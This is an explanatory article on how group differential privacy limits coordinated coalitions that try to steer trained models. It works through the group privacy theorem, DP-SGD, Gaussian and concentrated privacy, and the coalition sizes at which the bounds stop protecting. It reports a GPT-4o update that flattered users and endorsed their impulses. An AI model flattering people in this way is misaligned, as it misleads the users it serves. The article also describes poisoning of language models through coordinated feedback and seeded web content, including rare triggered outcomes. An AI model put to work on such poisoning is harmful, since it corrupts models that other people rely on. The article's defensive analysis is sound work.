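# Group differential privacy as a limit on coalitions that steer trained models

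## What does differential privacy promise about one person's influence on a model?

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one item of data can affect the result of a computation. Researchers devised it in 2006 to protect the privacy of people in a database. If an analysis comes out almost the same with or without Alice's record, its results reveal almost nothing about Alice. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau now use it, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Apart from protecting privacy, the limit also means that a person who submits a false record can hardly affect the result.

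Suppose a company tunes a chatbot on the judgements of 100,000 people. Each person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the marked ones. Before the judging begins, 500 of these people agree to mark whichever answer is more favorable to a certain brand of mattress. The company cannot tell them from people who like the mattress. How much can the 500 change the model's behavior?

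Companies train models on votes from the general public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, using a training signal built partly from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) lists the use of these clicks among several changes that together probably weakened the signal that had held flattery in check. There is no sign that anyone had organised those users. Someone trying to exploit such feedback may not need many votes. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues found in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) that a few hundred votes from one ordinary user could durably change a model that trains on feedback.

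The company might look for a tuning method that is strategyproof, meaning that labellers never gain by lying. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study RLHF, the usual family of methods for tuning models on human judgements. They prove that two existing methods for combining different people's preferences are not strategyproof, and that under one of them a single labeller can ruin the result for everybody else. In their example, the labeller gains influence over the final model by exaggerating a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody, including the labeller, cares about. However, with ten labellers, any strategyproof method delivers in the worst case at most a tenth of the average benefit that the best model would deliver. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026)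 describes a more hopeful special case, in which RLHF converges to a strategyproof voting rule when labellers can choose only which answer to favour, and not how strongly.

Differential privacy is a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness, since participants may still gain a little by lying. McSherry and Talwar observed in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* that participants with a limited effect on the outcome have a limited incentive to lie. The limit applies to every record, so the company never has to work out who is lying. But it applies to each record separately, and the 500 mattress voters are acting together. Strategyproof methods in general offer no protection against collusion, according to Pai and Roth's *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013). Differential privacy offers some, because the group privacy theorem extends the limit to k records that change together, though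 the limit loosens roughly in proportion to k.

### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. Call them D and D′, and write M for the training procedure. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

S can be the set of models with any property, such as recommending the mattress in more than half of conversations about beds. Changing one record can raise the probability that the trained model is in S to at most e^ε times its original value, plus δ. Here ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance.

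If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, then e^ε is about 1.105. If honest data would produce a mattress-recommending model with probability 10%, changing one record can raise that probability to at most about 11%. It can't lower the probability below about 9%, because the inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped. The swapped inequality also gives a tighter upper bound for likely outcomes. If an outcome has probability 90%, the probability that it doesn't happen is 10%. One changed record can't reduce that 10% below about 9%, so it can't raise the outcome's probability above about 91%. A larger ε permits much larger changes. At ε = 1, one changed record can raise a 10% probability to about 27%.

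All of these are probabilities over runs of training. Private training draws records at random and adds random noise, so two runs on identical data produce different models, and the guarantee applies to the distribution of possible models. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016), the journal version of the paper that introduced the definition, states that the probabilities come from the procedure's own random choices. If the company could train 1,000 times on honest data, it might get about 100 models that recommend the mattress; with one false record, it would expect at most about 111. In practice it trains once and gets one model, which may or may not recommend the mattress. The guarantee limits how much the false record can change the probability of that recommendation, but it does not ensure that the model is good. If training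 on honest data is already likely to produce a model that recommends the mattress, training with the false record will be too.

The allowance δ needs to be tiny. Suppose the company draws one of its 100,000 judges by lot and builds exactly the model that judge asks for. Each judge has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of dictating the result, so the scheme satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001, even though one judge always has complete control over the model. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, therefore prefer a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records.

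Papers also define "differing in one record" in different ways. For Abadi and colleagues, one dataset contains a record that the other lacks. For Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, one record replaces another. The second definition fits misreporting better, because a dishonest judge submits a false judgement in place of an honest one. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a guarantee of ε for adding or removing a record becomes, as Dwork and colleagues remark, a guarantee of 2ε for replacing it. The unit that the guarantee protects, called the privacy unit, can also be a single label or everything that one person contributed.

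### One step of private training

The standard way to train a neural network under this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi and colleagues put into its modern form. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent improves a model in many small steps. Each step takes a random batch of records and computes a gradient for each one. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per model parameter, that gives the direction in which the model's error on that record increases fastest. The step then moves the parameters the opposite way. DP-SGD adds clipping and noise, so one step runs as follows.

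1. Each record enters the batch with a fixed probability, the sampling rate γ. At γ = 1%, the company's 100,000 judgements yield a batch of about 1,000.
2. The procedure computes each record's gradient g and measures its length. If the length exceeds a limit C, the procedure shrinks g to length C and keeps its direction. Shorter gradients stay as they are.
3. It sums the clipped gradients and adds a random number to every coordinate of the sum. These numbers come from a bell curve with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
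4. It divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size and moves the parameters a small distance against the result.

Clipping limits each record's influence. If C = 1, adding or removing one record moves the sum of clipped gradients by at most 1, whatever the record contains. Without clipping, one unusual record might have a gradient a thousand times longer than the others and dominate the model's update. But even with clipping, anyone who could compare the sums with and without the record would see the difference. Jagielski and colleagues point out that clipping alone therefore gives no formal privacy.

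Noise hides the influence that a single record still has after clipping. With σ = 4, the noise along any given direction has a standard deviation of 4, so it is typically several times larger than one record's push of 1. A signal that many records share survives the noise, as it must for training to work. If 1,000 gradients pull the same way, their sum can reach 1,000, and noise of 4 barely affects it. The mattress voters also benefit from this. About five of the 500 land in an average batch, and five aligned gradients can push the sum by 5, which is more than the noise's standard deviation.

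A run consists of thousands of such steps, and each uses a little of the privacy budget. A calculation called a privacy accountant combines these amounts into one ε for the whole run. Simply adding them would overstate the total, because every step draws fresh noise and the chance effects partly cancel. In the analysis by Abadi and colleagues, ε grows roughly in proportion to γ√T/σ, where γ is the chance that a record is used in a given step, T is the number of steps and σ is the noise level. Quadrupling the number of steps therefore roughly doubles ε, and doubling the noise roughly halves it. In their worked example, γ = 1%, σ = 4, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.00001, so each record is used about 100 times. The accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26 for the run, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier general theorem.

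An ε of 1.26 allows the addition or removal of one record to raise an outcome's probability from 10% to about 35%. For replacing one record, ε doubles to 2.52 and the limit rises to about 93%, which is hardly a restraint. Both limits are based on ε and δ alone and ignore how DP-SGD works, so they overstate what one record can really do. More noise would lower them but would also reduce accuracy, a loss that the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes as often significant.

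### From privacy to influence

The inequality in the definition holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including pairs where the differing record was carefully crafted to manipulate the model. Abadi and colleagues also allow for an adversary who controls some or all of the remaining data. Privacy researchers read the inequality as a limit on what the model reveals about a record, but it also limits how much that record can affect the model.

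*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) turns this reading into a theorem. The attacker knows the entire dataset and the training algorithm, including the noise distribution, but not the particular noise drawn in a run. A nonnegative cost measures how far a trained model falls short of the attacker's goal. When δ = 0, an attacker who changes one record can't reduce the average cost below e^(−ε) times its value on the unaltered data. At ε = 0.1, the reduction is at most about 10%. The attacker can't bring the average cost to zero unless it was already zero.

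The proof uses the fact that the average of a non-negative cost equals the sum, over all thresholds, of the probability that the cost exceeds the threshold. Each of these is the probability that training produces a model in a particular set. Differential privacy prevents each probability from shrinking by more than a factor of e to the power ε, so the average cannot shrink by more than that either. When δ is above zero, Ma and colleagues need the cost to have an upper limit, and their bound no longer rules out an average cost of zero.

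The same argument limits the incentive to lie. Pai and Roth show that if each person's satisfaction with the model is scored from 0 to 1 and ε is at most 1, nobody can gain more than 2ε on average by misreporting. They also note the drawback that when no single report matters much, every report, including a careless one, is nearly as good for the person making it as an honest one. The guarantee removes most of the reward for lying but doesn't reward honesty, so the company would have to give people some other reason to judge with care.

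### Coalitions and steering

Here, a coalition is a set of k privacy units whose contents people choose jointly to move a model towards a shared goal. Steering means raising the probability that training produces a model the coalition prefers. When the privacy unit is a single record, one person who contributes fifty judgements counts as a coalition of fifty.

Some steering is hostile. The Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of propaganda items, almost certainly to shape what language models produce, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). In November 2024, Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, held 37 articles from the network. A year later it held roughly 40,000 in English. Archived pages do not necessarily reach a model, since developers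 filter what they take. For example, DFRLab could not get a large Meta model to reproduce text from another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages.

Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that peptide companies spammed a Reddit forum for biohackers to influence ChatGPT and Google. Such posts may reach a chatbot through live web search rather than training, and differential privacy in training does not limit their influence through search.

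Many people would call some other campaigns fair. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of job applicants who all put the same formatting tag in their CVs so that an automated profiling system learns to associate the tag with a skill employers want. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) examines music listeners who coordinate their playlists to win more exposure for underrepresented artists. One altered playlist has little effect, so the strategy needs many participants. *Performative Prediction* (2023) mentions similar work on raising prices on ride-hailing platforms.

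Feedback can move a model even when the people giving it have not coordinated. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) simulates people who tend to choose the chatbot closest to their own politics, and whose feedback then pulls it towards them. They are not a coalition, because they choose their feedback separately. A group bound would still apply to their records in the same way, because it depends on how many records change, regardless of the reason.

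Dwork and colleagues intended differential privacy to allow an analysis to learn what many records have in common. In their example, a study finds that smoking is associated with lung disease, and anyone who knows that Alice smokes can infer that she is at risk, whether or not she took part. The definition permits this inference because the finding depends on the whole sample. A large enough coalition can plant a pattern that the training algorithm cannot distinguish from such a finding. Clipping and noise limit the influence of smaller coalitions, whatever their cause. Solanki and colleagues consider this a drawback of private training because it hampers the job applicants as well as the propagandists.

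## How does the guarantee weaken when k records change together?

The definition covers pairs of datasets that differ in one record, but the mattress voters change 500. The group privacy theorem extends the guarantee to pairs that differ in more records. The theorem follows from the definition alone, so it holds for every differentially private training procedure, whatever the changed records contain.

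### The theorem without δ

Take δ = 0 first. Let D₀ be the honest dataset and let Dₖ be the dataset after k judges have replaced their honest votes. Put these judges in any order, and let Dᵢ be the dataset in which only the first i of them have switched. Then D₀ and D₁ differ in one record, D₁ and D₂ differ in one record, and so on up to Dₖ. For any set S of models, each of these steps multiplies the probability of S by at most e^ε:

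$$\Pr[M(D_k)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_{k-1})\in S]\le e^{2\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_{k-2})\in S]\le\dots\le e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_0)\in S].$$

The intermediate datasets are used only in the proof, and the company never trains on them. The product kε is the group loss, the privacy budget that applies to the k records together. The same chain in the other direction shows that k records can't reduce the probability of S by more than a factor of e^(kε) either.

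The group's privacy loss, kε, grows in proportion to k, so the limit on how much the group can multiply a probability, e^(kε), grows exponentially. With ε = 0.1, five changed records can multiply a probability by at most 1.65, ten by 2.72 and twenty by 7.39. For the 500 mattress voters, kε is 50 and the limit is e^50, or about 5 × 10^21.

The number of steps depends on which datasets count as neighbours. If the company's guarantee covers adding or removing one record, replacing k records takes 2k steps, and the group loss is 2kε.

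### The allowance δ

When δ is above zero, every step also adds δ. Write pᵢ for the probability of S when the company trains on Dᵢ. The first step gives p₁ ≤ e^ε p₀ + δ. The second step multiplies all of that by e^ε, including the δ, and adds another δ:

$$p_2\le e^{\varepsilon}(e^{\varepsilon}p_0+\delta)+\delta=e^{2\varepsilon}p_0+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta.$$

After k steps the result is

$$p_k\le e^{k\varepsilon}p_0+\delta\left(1+e^{\varepsilon}+\dots+e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right)=e^{k\varepsilon}p_0+\delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

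The last equality is the formula for a geometric series. The exponential growth comes from the early steps, because each δ is multiplied by e^ε at every later step. The δ from the first step becomes e^((k−1)ε)δ, while the δ from the last step is unchanged. If ε = 0, each factor is 1 and the sum is kδ. For example, in the scheme that draws one of 100,000 judges by lot, a coalition of 500 wins the draw with probability 0.5%, which is 500δ.

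Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, state the theorem in this closed form and apply it to k malicious users in federated learning, where many users train a shared model on their own devices. Other papers use a looser allowance, k·e^(kε)·δ, which comes from rounding each of the k terms in the sum up to e^(kε). Vadhan (2017), in *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy*, reports that he had omitted the factor k in several applications of the theorem. He adds that the same proof allows 1/(e^ε − 1) in place of k, which gives almost exactly the closed form.

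The table gives the multiplier and the closed-form allowance for δ = 0.000001.

| k | Multiplier, ε = 0.1 | Allowance, ε = 0.1 | Multiplier, ε = 1 | Allowance, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.000001 | 2.72 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 0.000006 | 148 | 0.000086 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 0.000016 | 22,026 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 7.39 | 0.000061 | 485 million | 282 (above 1) |

Once the allowance reaches 1, the bound is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. This happens at k = 15 when ε = 1 and at k = 116 when ε = 0.1. With the looser form, it happens at k = 12 and k = 93, respectively. For most outcomes, the multiplier makes the bound useless at much smaller values of k.

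A smaller δ helps only a little. At ε = 1, making δ a thousand times smaller moves the breaking point from 15 records to 22. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Bun and Steinke, 2016) gives the general rule that the guarantee becomes vacuous at a group size on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε, which grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks. Very small values of δ can also cause numerical problems in software. To guarantee a δ of one in a million for a group of k, a company must start from a far smaller δ for one record. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) reports that, for a run of 2,000 steps with σ = 1 and a sampling rate of 1%, a widely used privacy library returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more, purely because of numerical problems at tiny δ.

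### Can the theorem be improved?

The guarantee must weaken somewhat as k grows, because a model that learns anything must respond to its data. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this by imagining a change to every record. If ε is much smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records, then nε is close to zero and even replacing the entire dataset barely changes the distribution of results.

One of the oldest private procedures shows that the loss does have to grow as fast as kε. Suppose the company only wants to publish how many judges preferred the mattress answer. It counts the votes and adds noise from the Laplace distribution, whose density at y is proportional to e^(−ε|y|). One changed vote moves the count by 1, and Dwork and colleagues show that this changes the density at any published value by a factor of at most e^ε. A coalition of k can move the count by k, which changes the density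 by a factor of up to e^(kε).

With ε = 0.1 and honest data, the published number exceeds the honest count by more than 30 with probability ½e^(−3), or 2.5%. If 20 judges switch to the mattress, the noise only has to exceed 10, and the probability rises to ½e^(−1), or 18.4%. The ratio is exactly e², the factor in the theorem. So no theorem that covers all ε-private procedures can have a smaller multiplier than e^(kε).

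δ can also grow exponentially in an actual rule. If the company recommends the mattress only when at least one judge voted for it and the noisy count exceeds 14.12, its rule satisfies the definition with ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001. The company never recommends the mattress when it gets no votes, and does so in about one in a million runs when it gets one. Ten votes raise the probability to 0.8%, compared with the theorem's upper bound of 1.3%, and fourteen votes raise it to 44%, compared with a bound of 70%.

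Algorithm designers deliberately use this loss of group protection. Bun and Steinke discuss counting how many records fall into each of T categories. With δ = 0, an accurate answer requires a number of records that grows with the logarithm of T. With δ above zero, about ln(1/δ)/ε records are enough for any T, which is also the group size at which the guarantee stops protecting the group.

### Trade-off functions

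For outcomes of moderate probability, however, the theorem overstates what a group can do. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0 and twenty changed votes again, an outcome with a 10% probability on honest data has a ceiling of 74%, which is 10% multiplied by e². With the noisy count, the group can raise that probability to only 66%.

The bound is loose because the proof uses the same inequality at every step. Once the outcome's probability passes about one half, the limit on how far a record can shrink the probability of the opposite outcome is tighter. If the proof switches to that limit there, the first sixteen steps raise the outcome's probability from 10% to at most 49.5%. The remaining four shrink the probability of the opposite outcome from 50.5% to at least 33.8%, so the outcome's probability is at most 66.2%, which agrees with the noisy count.

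Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, generalize this idea. They imagine an attacker who sees the trained model and tries to decide which of two neighbouring datasets produced it. The attacker can err with a false alarm or a miss. A trade-off function f gives the lowest miss rate any attacker could achieve at each false-alarm rate x. If f(x) is close to 1 − x, the attacker can hardly do better than guessing.

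The same function f also describes influence. If an outcome has probability x on one dataset, its probability on a neighbouring dataset is at most the ceiling c(x) = 1 − f(x). An (ε, δ) guarantee corresponds to a particular ceiling made of straight segments, but f can have other shapes, so it can describe a procedure's behaviour at every probability level.

The group theorem for trade-off functions has a short proof. If an outcome has probability x on D₀, it has probability at most c(x) on D₁ and, because c never decreases, at most c(c(x)) on D₂. After k changed records, the ceiling is c applied k times. In the notation of Dong and colleagues, a procedure with trade-off function f has the trade-off function 1 − (1 − f)^(∘k) for groups of k, where ∘k means that the function is applied k times. They show that this bound can't be improved in general.

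The difference can matter even when the ordinary bound no longer rules anything out. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, the closed-form allowance for 15 records is 1.9, which is higher than any probability can be. Applying the ceiling fifteen times still gives a weak limit of 89% on the probability of an outcome that was impossible on honest data.

Dong and colleagues also work out what happens when many records each have a small ε. If k grows while kε stays fixed, the ceiling for the group approaches

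$$c_k(x)=\begin{cases}e^{k\varepsilon}x, & x<\tfrac12 e^{-k\varepsilon}\\[2pt] 1-\dfrac{e^{-k\varepsilon}}{4x}, & \tfrac12 e^{-k\varepsilon}\le x\le\tfrac12\\[6pt] 1-e^{-k\varepsilon}(1-x), & x>\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

This is exactly the ceiling for a count with Laplace noise. The approximation is good even for small groups. With k = 4 and kε = 1, it is within 0.005 everywhere. Only outcomes in the first line can become the full e^(kε) times more likely, and these are rare on honest data. The middle line is curved, and no (ε, δ) pair produces a curve. Dong and colleagues conclude that such pairs are not expressive enough to measure privacy for groups.

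### Gaussian noise and concentrated privacy

DP-SGD uses Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, the kind for which groups are simplest to analyse. Suppose a procedure publishes one number plus Gaussian noise, and let μ be the largest change that one record can make to the number, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If the standard deviation is ten times that largest change, μ = 0.1. To detect the record, an attacker must tell apart two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. Dong and colleagues call a guarantee μ-Gaussian differential privacy if it makes detection at least this hard.

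If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z, the ceiling is

$$c(x)=\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(x)+\mu\right).$$

The formula converts the probability x to a position on the bell curve, moves that position μ to the right, and converts it back. Applying it k times moves the position by kμ, because each conversion back cancels the next conversion. So a procedure with parameter μ for one record has parameter kμ for a group of k. For a procedure that only adds noise to a sum, this is also clear without the formula, because k records can push the sum k times as far while the noise stays the same.

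Bun and Steinke measure the same thing differently, through the privacy loss. This is the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probability on one dataset and its probability on a neighbour. Under ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, the loss never exceeds ε. Under Gaussian noise it can be arbitrarily large, but large values are very rare. Zero-concentrated differential privacy therefore limits the whole distribution of the loss with one parameter, ρ. Formally, for every number a above 1,

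$$D_a(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{a-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\left(\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right)^{a-1}\right]\le\rho\,a,$$

where P and Q are the output distributions on neighbouring datasets. The quantity on the left is the Rényi divergence of order a, a measure of how different P and Q are. Roughly, the condition makes the loss behave like a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, or better.

For groups of k, ρ becomes k²ρ. Bun and Steinke prove this by induction. They can't simply add up k divergences, which would give kρ, because Rényi divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. They prove a substitute for it. For any intermediate distribution R and any k above 1,

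$$D_a(P\,\|\,Q)\le\frac{ka}{ka-1}\,D_{\frac{ka-1}{k-1}}(P\,\|\,R)+D_{ka}(R\,\|\,Q).$$

Let P and Q come from datasets that differ in k records, and let R come from a dataset that differs from P's in k − 1 records and from Q's in one. Suppose the claim holds for groups of k − 1. Then the first term is at most

$$\frac{ka}{ka-1}\cdot(k-1)^2\rho\cdot\frac{ka-1}{k-1}=k(k-1)\rho\,a,$$

and the second is at most kρa. They add up to k²ρa, which completes the step. Gaussian noise attains this bound exactly for every a, so k² is the best possible factor.

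Dwork and Rothblum found nearly the same growth in an earlier paper with the same main title, *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016). Their result applies to a slightly stricter definition and only to groups that are small relative to the privacy parameter, but their proof shows where the square comes from. They describe each change by the mean m of its privacy loss and by a number τ that limits how widely the loss varies. When one change follows another, the main terms in their bound on the combined mean are m₁ + m₂ + τ₁τ₂. The product τ₁τ₂ appears because both changes can push the output in the same direction. For Gaussian noise, each m equals τ²/2, so these terms add up to (τ₁ + τ₂)²/2.

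The factors k and k² describe the same growth in different parameters. Dong and colleagues prove that a μ-Gaussian guarantee, where μ is a distance between two bell curves, implies a concentrated guarantee with ρ = μ²/2. If k records turn μ into kμ, then ρ becomes (kμ)²/2, which is k² times its old value. Similarly, Bun and Steinke show that a pure differential privacy guarantee of ε implies ρ = ε²/2, so replacing ε with kε also multiplies ρ by k².

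Changing k records in one run weakens the guarantee more than changing one record in k runs. When a company publishes the results of k separate private analyses of the same data, their ρ values add up to kρ, so for Gaussian noise μ grows only by a factor of √k. Each analysis has fresh noise, which partly cancels. Records in the same analysis share the same noise, so nothing cancels if their contributions point the same way.

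A concentrated guarantee can also be turned back into an (ε, δ) pair. By Bun and Steinke's conversion, a group of k has

$$\varepsilon_k=k^2\rho+2k\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)}$$

for any δ one cares to choose. Here δ need not grow with k at all. The price is that ε grows slightly faster than k: with ρ = 0.005 and δ = 0.000001 it is 0.53 for one record and 12.5 for twenty, about 24 times as much.

### What an (ε, δ) pair leaves out

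For the same procedure, group bounds computed from a single (ε, δ) pair can be much looser than those computed from the Gaussian formula. Gaussian noise with μ = 0.1, and so ρ = 0.005, satisfies the ordinary definition with ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.000001, by the exact conversion of Dong and colleagues. If an outcome has probability 10% on honest data, the group theorem applied to this pair limits its probability to 74% when five records change and 98% when ten change. The Gaussian formula gives limits of 22% and 39%.

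Both calculations are correct, but they use different information. This procedure's privacy loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 and very rarely exceeds 0.4. The pair (ε, δ) describes only those rare extremes. The theorem must cover every procedure with the same ε and δ, including one whose loss is close to 0.4 all the time, so it multiplies 0.4 by k. For 33 records, the theorem's allowance exceeds 1, so it rules out nothing. If an outcome has a probability of 1 in 10,000 when all the records are honest, the Gaussian formula still keeps its probability below 34% when 33 of them change.

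The parameter ρ also loses some information, though less. A Gaussian guarantee implies a concentrated one, but not the reverse. Dong and colleagues compare Gaussian noise at μ = ε with randomised response, in which a person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and falsely otherwise. Both satisfy the concentrated guarantee with ρ = ε²/2. But for ε = 0.1, changing the person's answer can shift the probability of some outcome by 5.0 percentage points under randomised response, and by at most 4.0 under Gaussian noise. Only the full trade-off function distinguishes the two at every level of probability.

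For real training runs, kε and its allowance are therefore a safe starting point, but they may be far too loose. Ganesh argues that the conversion from single records to groups is unlikely to be tight for any particular procedure because it ignores the rest of the curve. For DP-SGD, he instead computes the group guarantee directly from the noise and the random sampling of records.

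## At what size does the bound stop restraining a coalition?

As a rule of thumb, the bound stops restraining a coalition at 1/ε records, which is ten records when ε = 0.1. Pai and Roth state the guarantee against collusion for k changed records, where k is much smaller than 1/ε. In that range e^(kε) is close to 1 + kε, so the changes alter any average by only a small percentage. The approximation fails for larger k, but when δ = 0 the group privacy theorem still constrains coalitions of every size, and for unlikely outcomes the constraint remains strong well past 1/ε.

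### The largest possible shift

Let p be the probability of an outcome on honest data and pₖ its probability after k records have changed. The theorem gives pₖ ≤ e^(kε)p. Applied to the opposite outcome, it gives 1 − pₖ ≥ e^(−kε)(1 − p). Together, the two inequalities give the ceiling

$$p_k\le\min\left(e^{k\varepsilon}p,\;1-e^{-k\varepsilon}(1-p)\right).$$

For unlikely outcomes the first expression is smaller, and the possible shift, (e^(kε) − 1)p, grows with p. For likely outcomes the second is smaller, and the possible shift, (1 − e^(−kε))(1 − p), falls as p grows. The largest shift is therefore at the crossing point, p = 1/(1 + e^(kε)), where the ceiling is e^(kε)/(1 + e^(kε)). The difference is

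$$\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{k\varepsilon}+1}=\tanh\left(\frac{k\varepsilon}{2}\right).$$

Changing k records can change the probability that the trained model has any given property by at most tanh(kε/2). Statisticians call the largest such change, over all properties, the total variation distance between the two distributions of trained models.

| Group loss kε | Records at ε = 0.1 | Largest shift, tanh(kε/2) | Outcome that can shift this far | Sharper limit for small ε |
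|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 47.5% to 52.5% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.24 | 38% to 62% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.46 | 27% to 73% | 0.39 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.76 | 12% to 88% | 0.63 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.7% to 99.3% | 0.92 |

The last column is 1 − e^(−kε/2), which follows from the curve Dong and colleagues derived for many records, each with a small ε.

At 1/ε records, the bound is weak. A coalition of that size might turn an outcome that would probably not have happened into one that probably will. But an outcome with a 10% probability on honest data still can't rise above 27%, which a company would find useful to know. At 5/ε records, the bound barely limits any outcome of ordinary probability. It never disappears entirely, but for the 500 mattress voters at ε = 0.1, the ceiling is within 2 × 10^(−22) of certainty, so the bound is useless in practice.

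### Rare outcomes

Suppose an outcome has a small probability β on honest data, and a coalition wants to make it as likely as not. It needs e^(kε)β to reach one half, so

$$k\ge\frac{\ln\left(1/(2\beta)\right)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With ε = 0.1, this takes about 16 records if the outcome's probability is 10%, 39 if it is 1% and 131 if it is one in a million. Each further thousandfold reduction in β adds 69 records.

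No general theorem can give a tighter limit, because the noisy count from the previous section reaches this one too. With ε = 0.1 and honest votes, the published number exceeds the true count by more than 131.2 about once in a million runs. If 131 judges switch their votes to the mattress, the count rises by 131, and the probability that the published number exceeds the honest count by more than 131.2 rises to 49%.

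The same calculation shows why privacy implies robustness to corrupted data. Suppose a private procedure has probability at most β of failing on an honest dataset, meaning that its result is far from what that dataset supports. If someone corrupts k of the records, the probability of failure is at most e^(kε)β. A procedure that was very reliable therefore remains fairly reliable, even if nobody designed it to resist corruption. Ma and colleagues consider this generality a main advantage of using privacy as a defence.

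The argument requires a value for β, however, and a company that trains a chatbot rarely has one. A formula gives β for simple procedures such as the noisy count. For a chatbot, training 1,000 times could show that an outcome is uncommon, but it couldn't distinguish a probability of one in ten thousand from one in a million. The outcome also has to be rare on honest data. A model trained on such data may be extremely unlikely to praise one brand in response to a secret phrase, but it could more easily mention the brand somewhat too often.

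These thresholds are a small share of the data. Wu (2021) concludes in *Properties of Differential Privacy* that a useful private algorithm needs an ε well above 1/n, where n is the number of records. For such an algorithm, 1/ε is therefore well below n. In the company's case, with 100,000 judges and ε = 0.1, ten records are 0.01% of the data and 131 are 0.13%.

### How δ ends the protection earlier

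When δ is above zero, the allowance from the group theorem gives even an impossible outcome some room to grow. Write a for δ/(e^ε − 1). Setting the closed-form bound equal to one half and solving for k gives

$$k\ge\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\left(\frac{\tfrac12+a}{\beta+a}\right).$$

So the bound treats an outcome of probability β almost as if its probability were β + a. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.000001, a is about 0.0000095, nearly ten times δ. Adding a lowers the number of records needed to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome to one half from 131 to 108. For an outcome that honest data could never produce, the number is 109, only one more. The bound becomes vacuous at 116 records, as the previous section found.

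A smaller δ restores the protection. At δ = 10^(−9) the threshold for the one-in-a-million outcome is back at 131, while at δ = 0.00001 it is only 86. δ hardly matters for common outcomes. For ten records at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.000001, it adds 0.000016 to a ceiling of 27%. A company that worries about rare and dangerous outcomes should therefore choose δ so that δ/ε is well below the probability of those outcomes.

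### When each person adds the noise

Under local differential privacy, where each person randomises their own data before the company receives it, the bound restrains coalitions much larger than 1/ε. *Heavy Hitters and the Structure of Local Privacy* (2017) proves that protection for a group of k people in this setting weakens roughly in proportion to √k. Each person draws independent noise, so the privacy losses of the k people partly cancel, as they do in k separate analyses. Their sum averages on the order of kε² and varies around that average by an amount on the order of √k·ε.

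Suppose every judge's vote passes through randomised response with ε = 0.1, so that the company receives the true vote with probability 52.5% and the opposite vote otherwise. If ten judges switch their votes, the probability of any outcome changes by at most about 12 percentage points. If a hundred switch, it changes by at most about 38. The general theorem gives looser limits of 46 points for ten judges and almost 100 for a hundred. The coalition can grow to about 1/ε² records, which is 100 here, before the bound for randomised response becomes weak.

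When the judges' devices add the noise, the limit depends on every device adding it as instructed. Coalition members who tamper with the software can send whatever they like, and the limit no longer applies to them. They can't avoid the noise this way if the company adds it itself. Adding noise on the devices also hides the honest votes from the company, which then needs many more of them to learn the same thing.

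### How far an attacker can cut its costs

A coalition may care about degrees of success. The mattress voters might count the share of conversations about beds in which the model fails to recommend their brand, and try to make this share as small as possible. The first section described how Ma and colleagues limit the effect of one record on such a cost. For k records they apply the result k times. If J is the average cost on honest data and Jₖ the average after the attack, then for any cost that is never negative, and with δ = 0,

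$$J_k\ge e^{-k\varepsilon}J.$$

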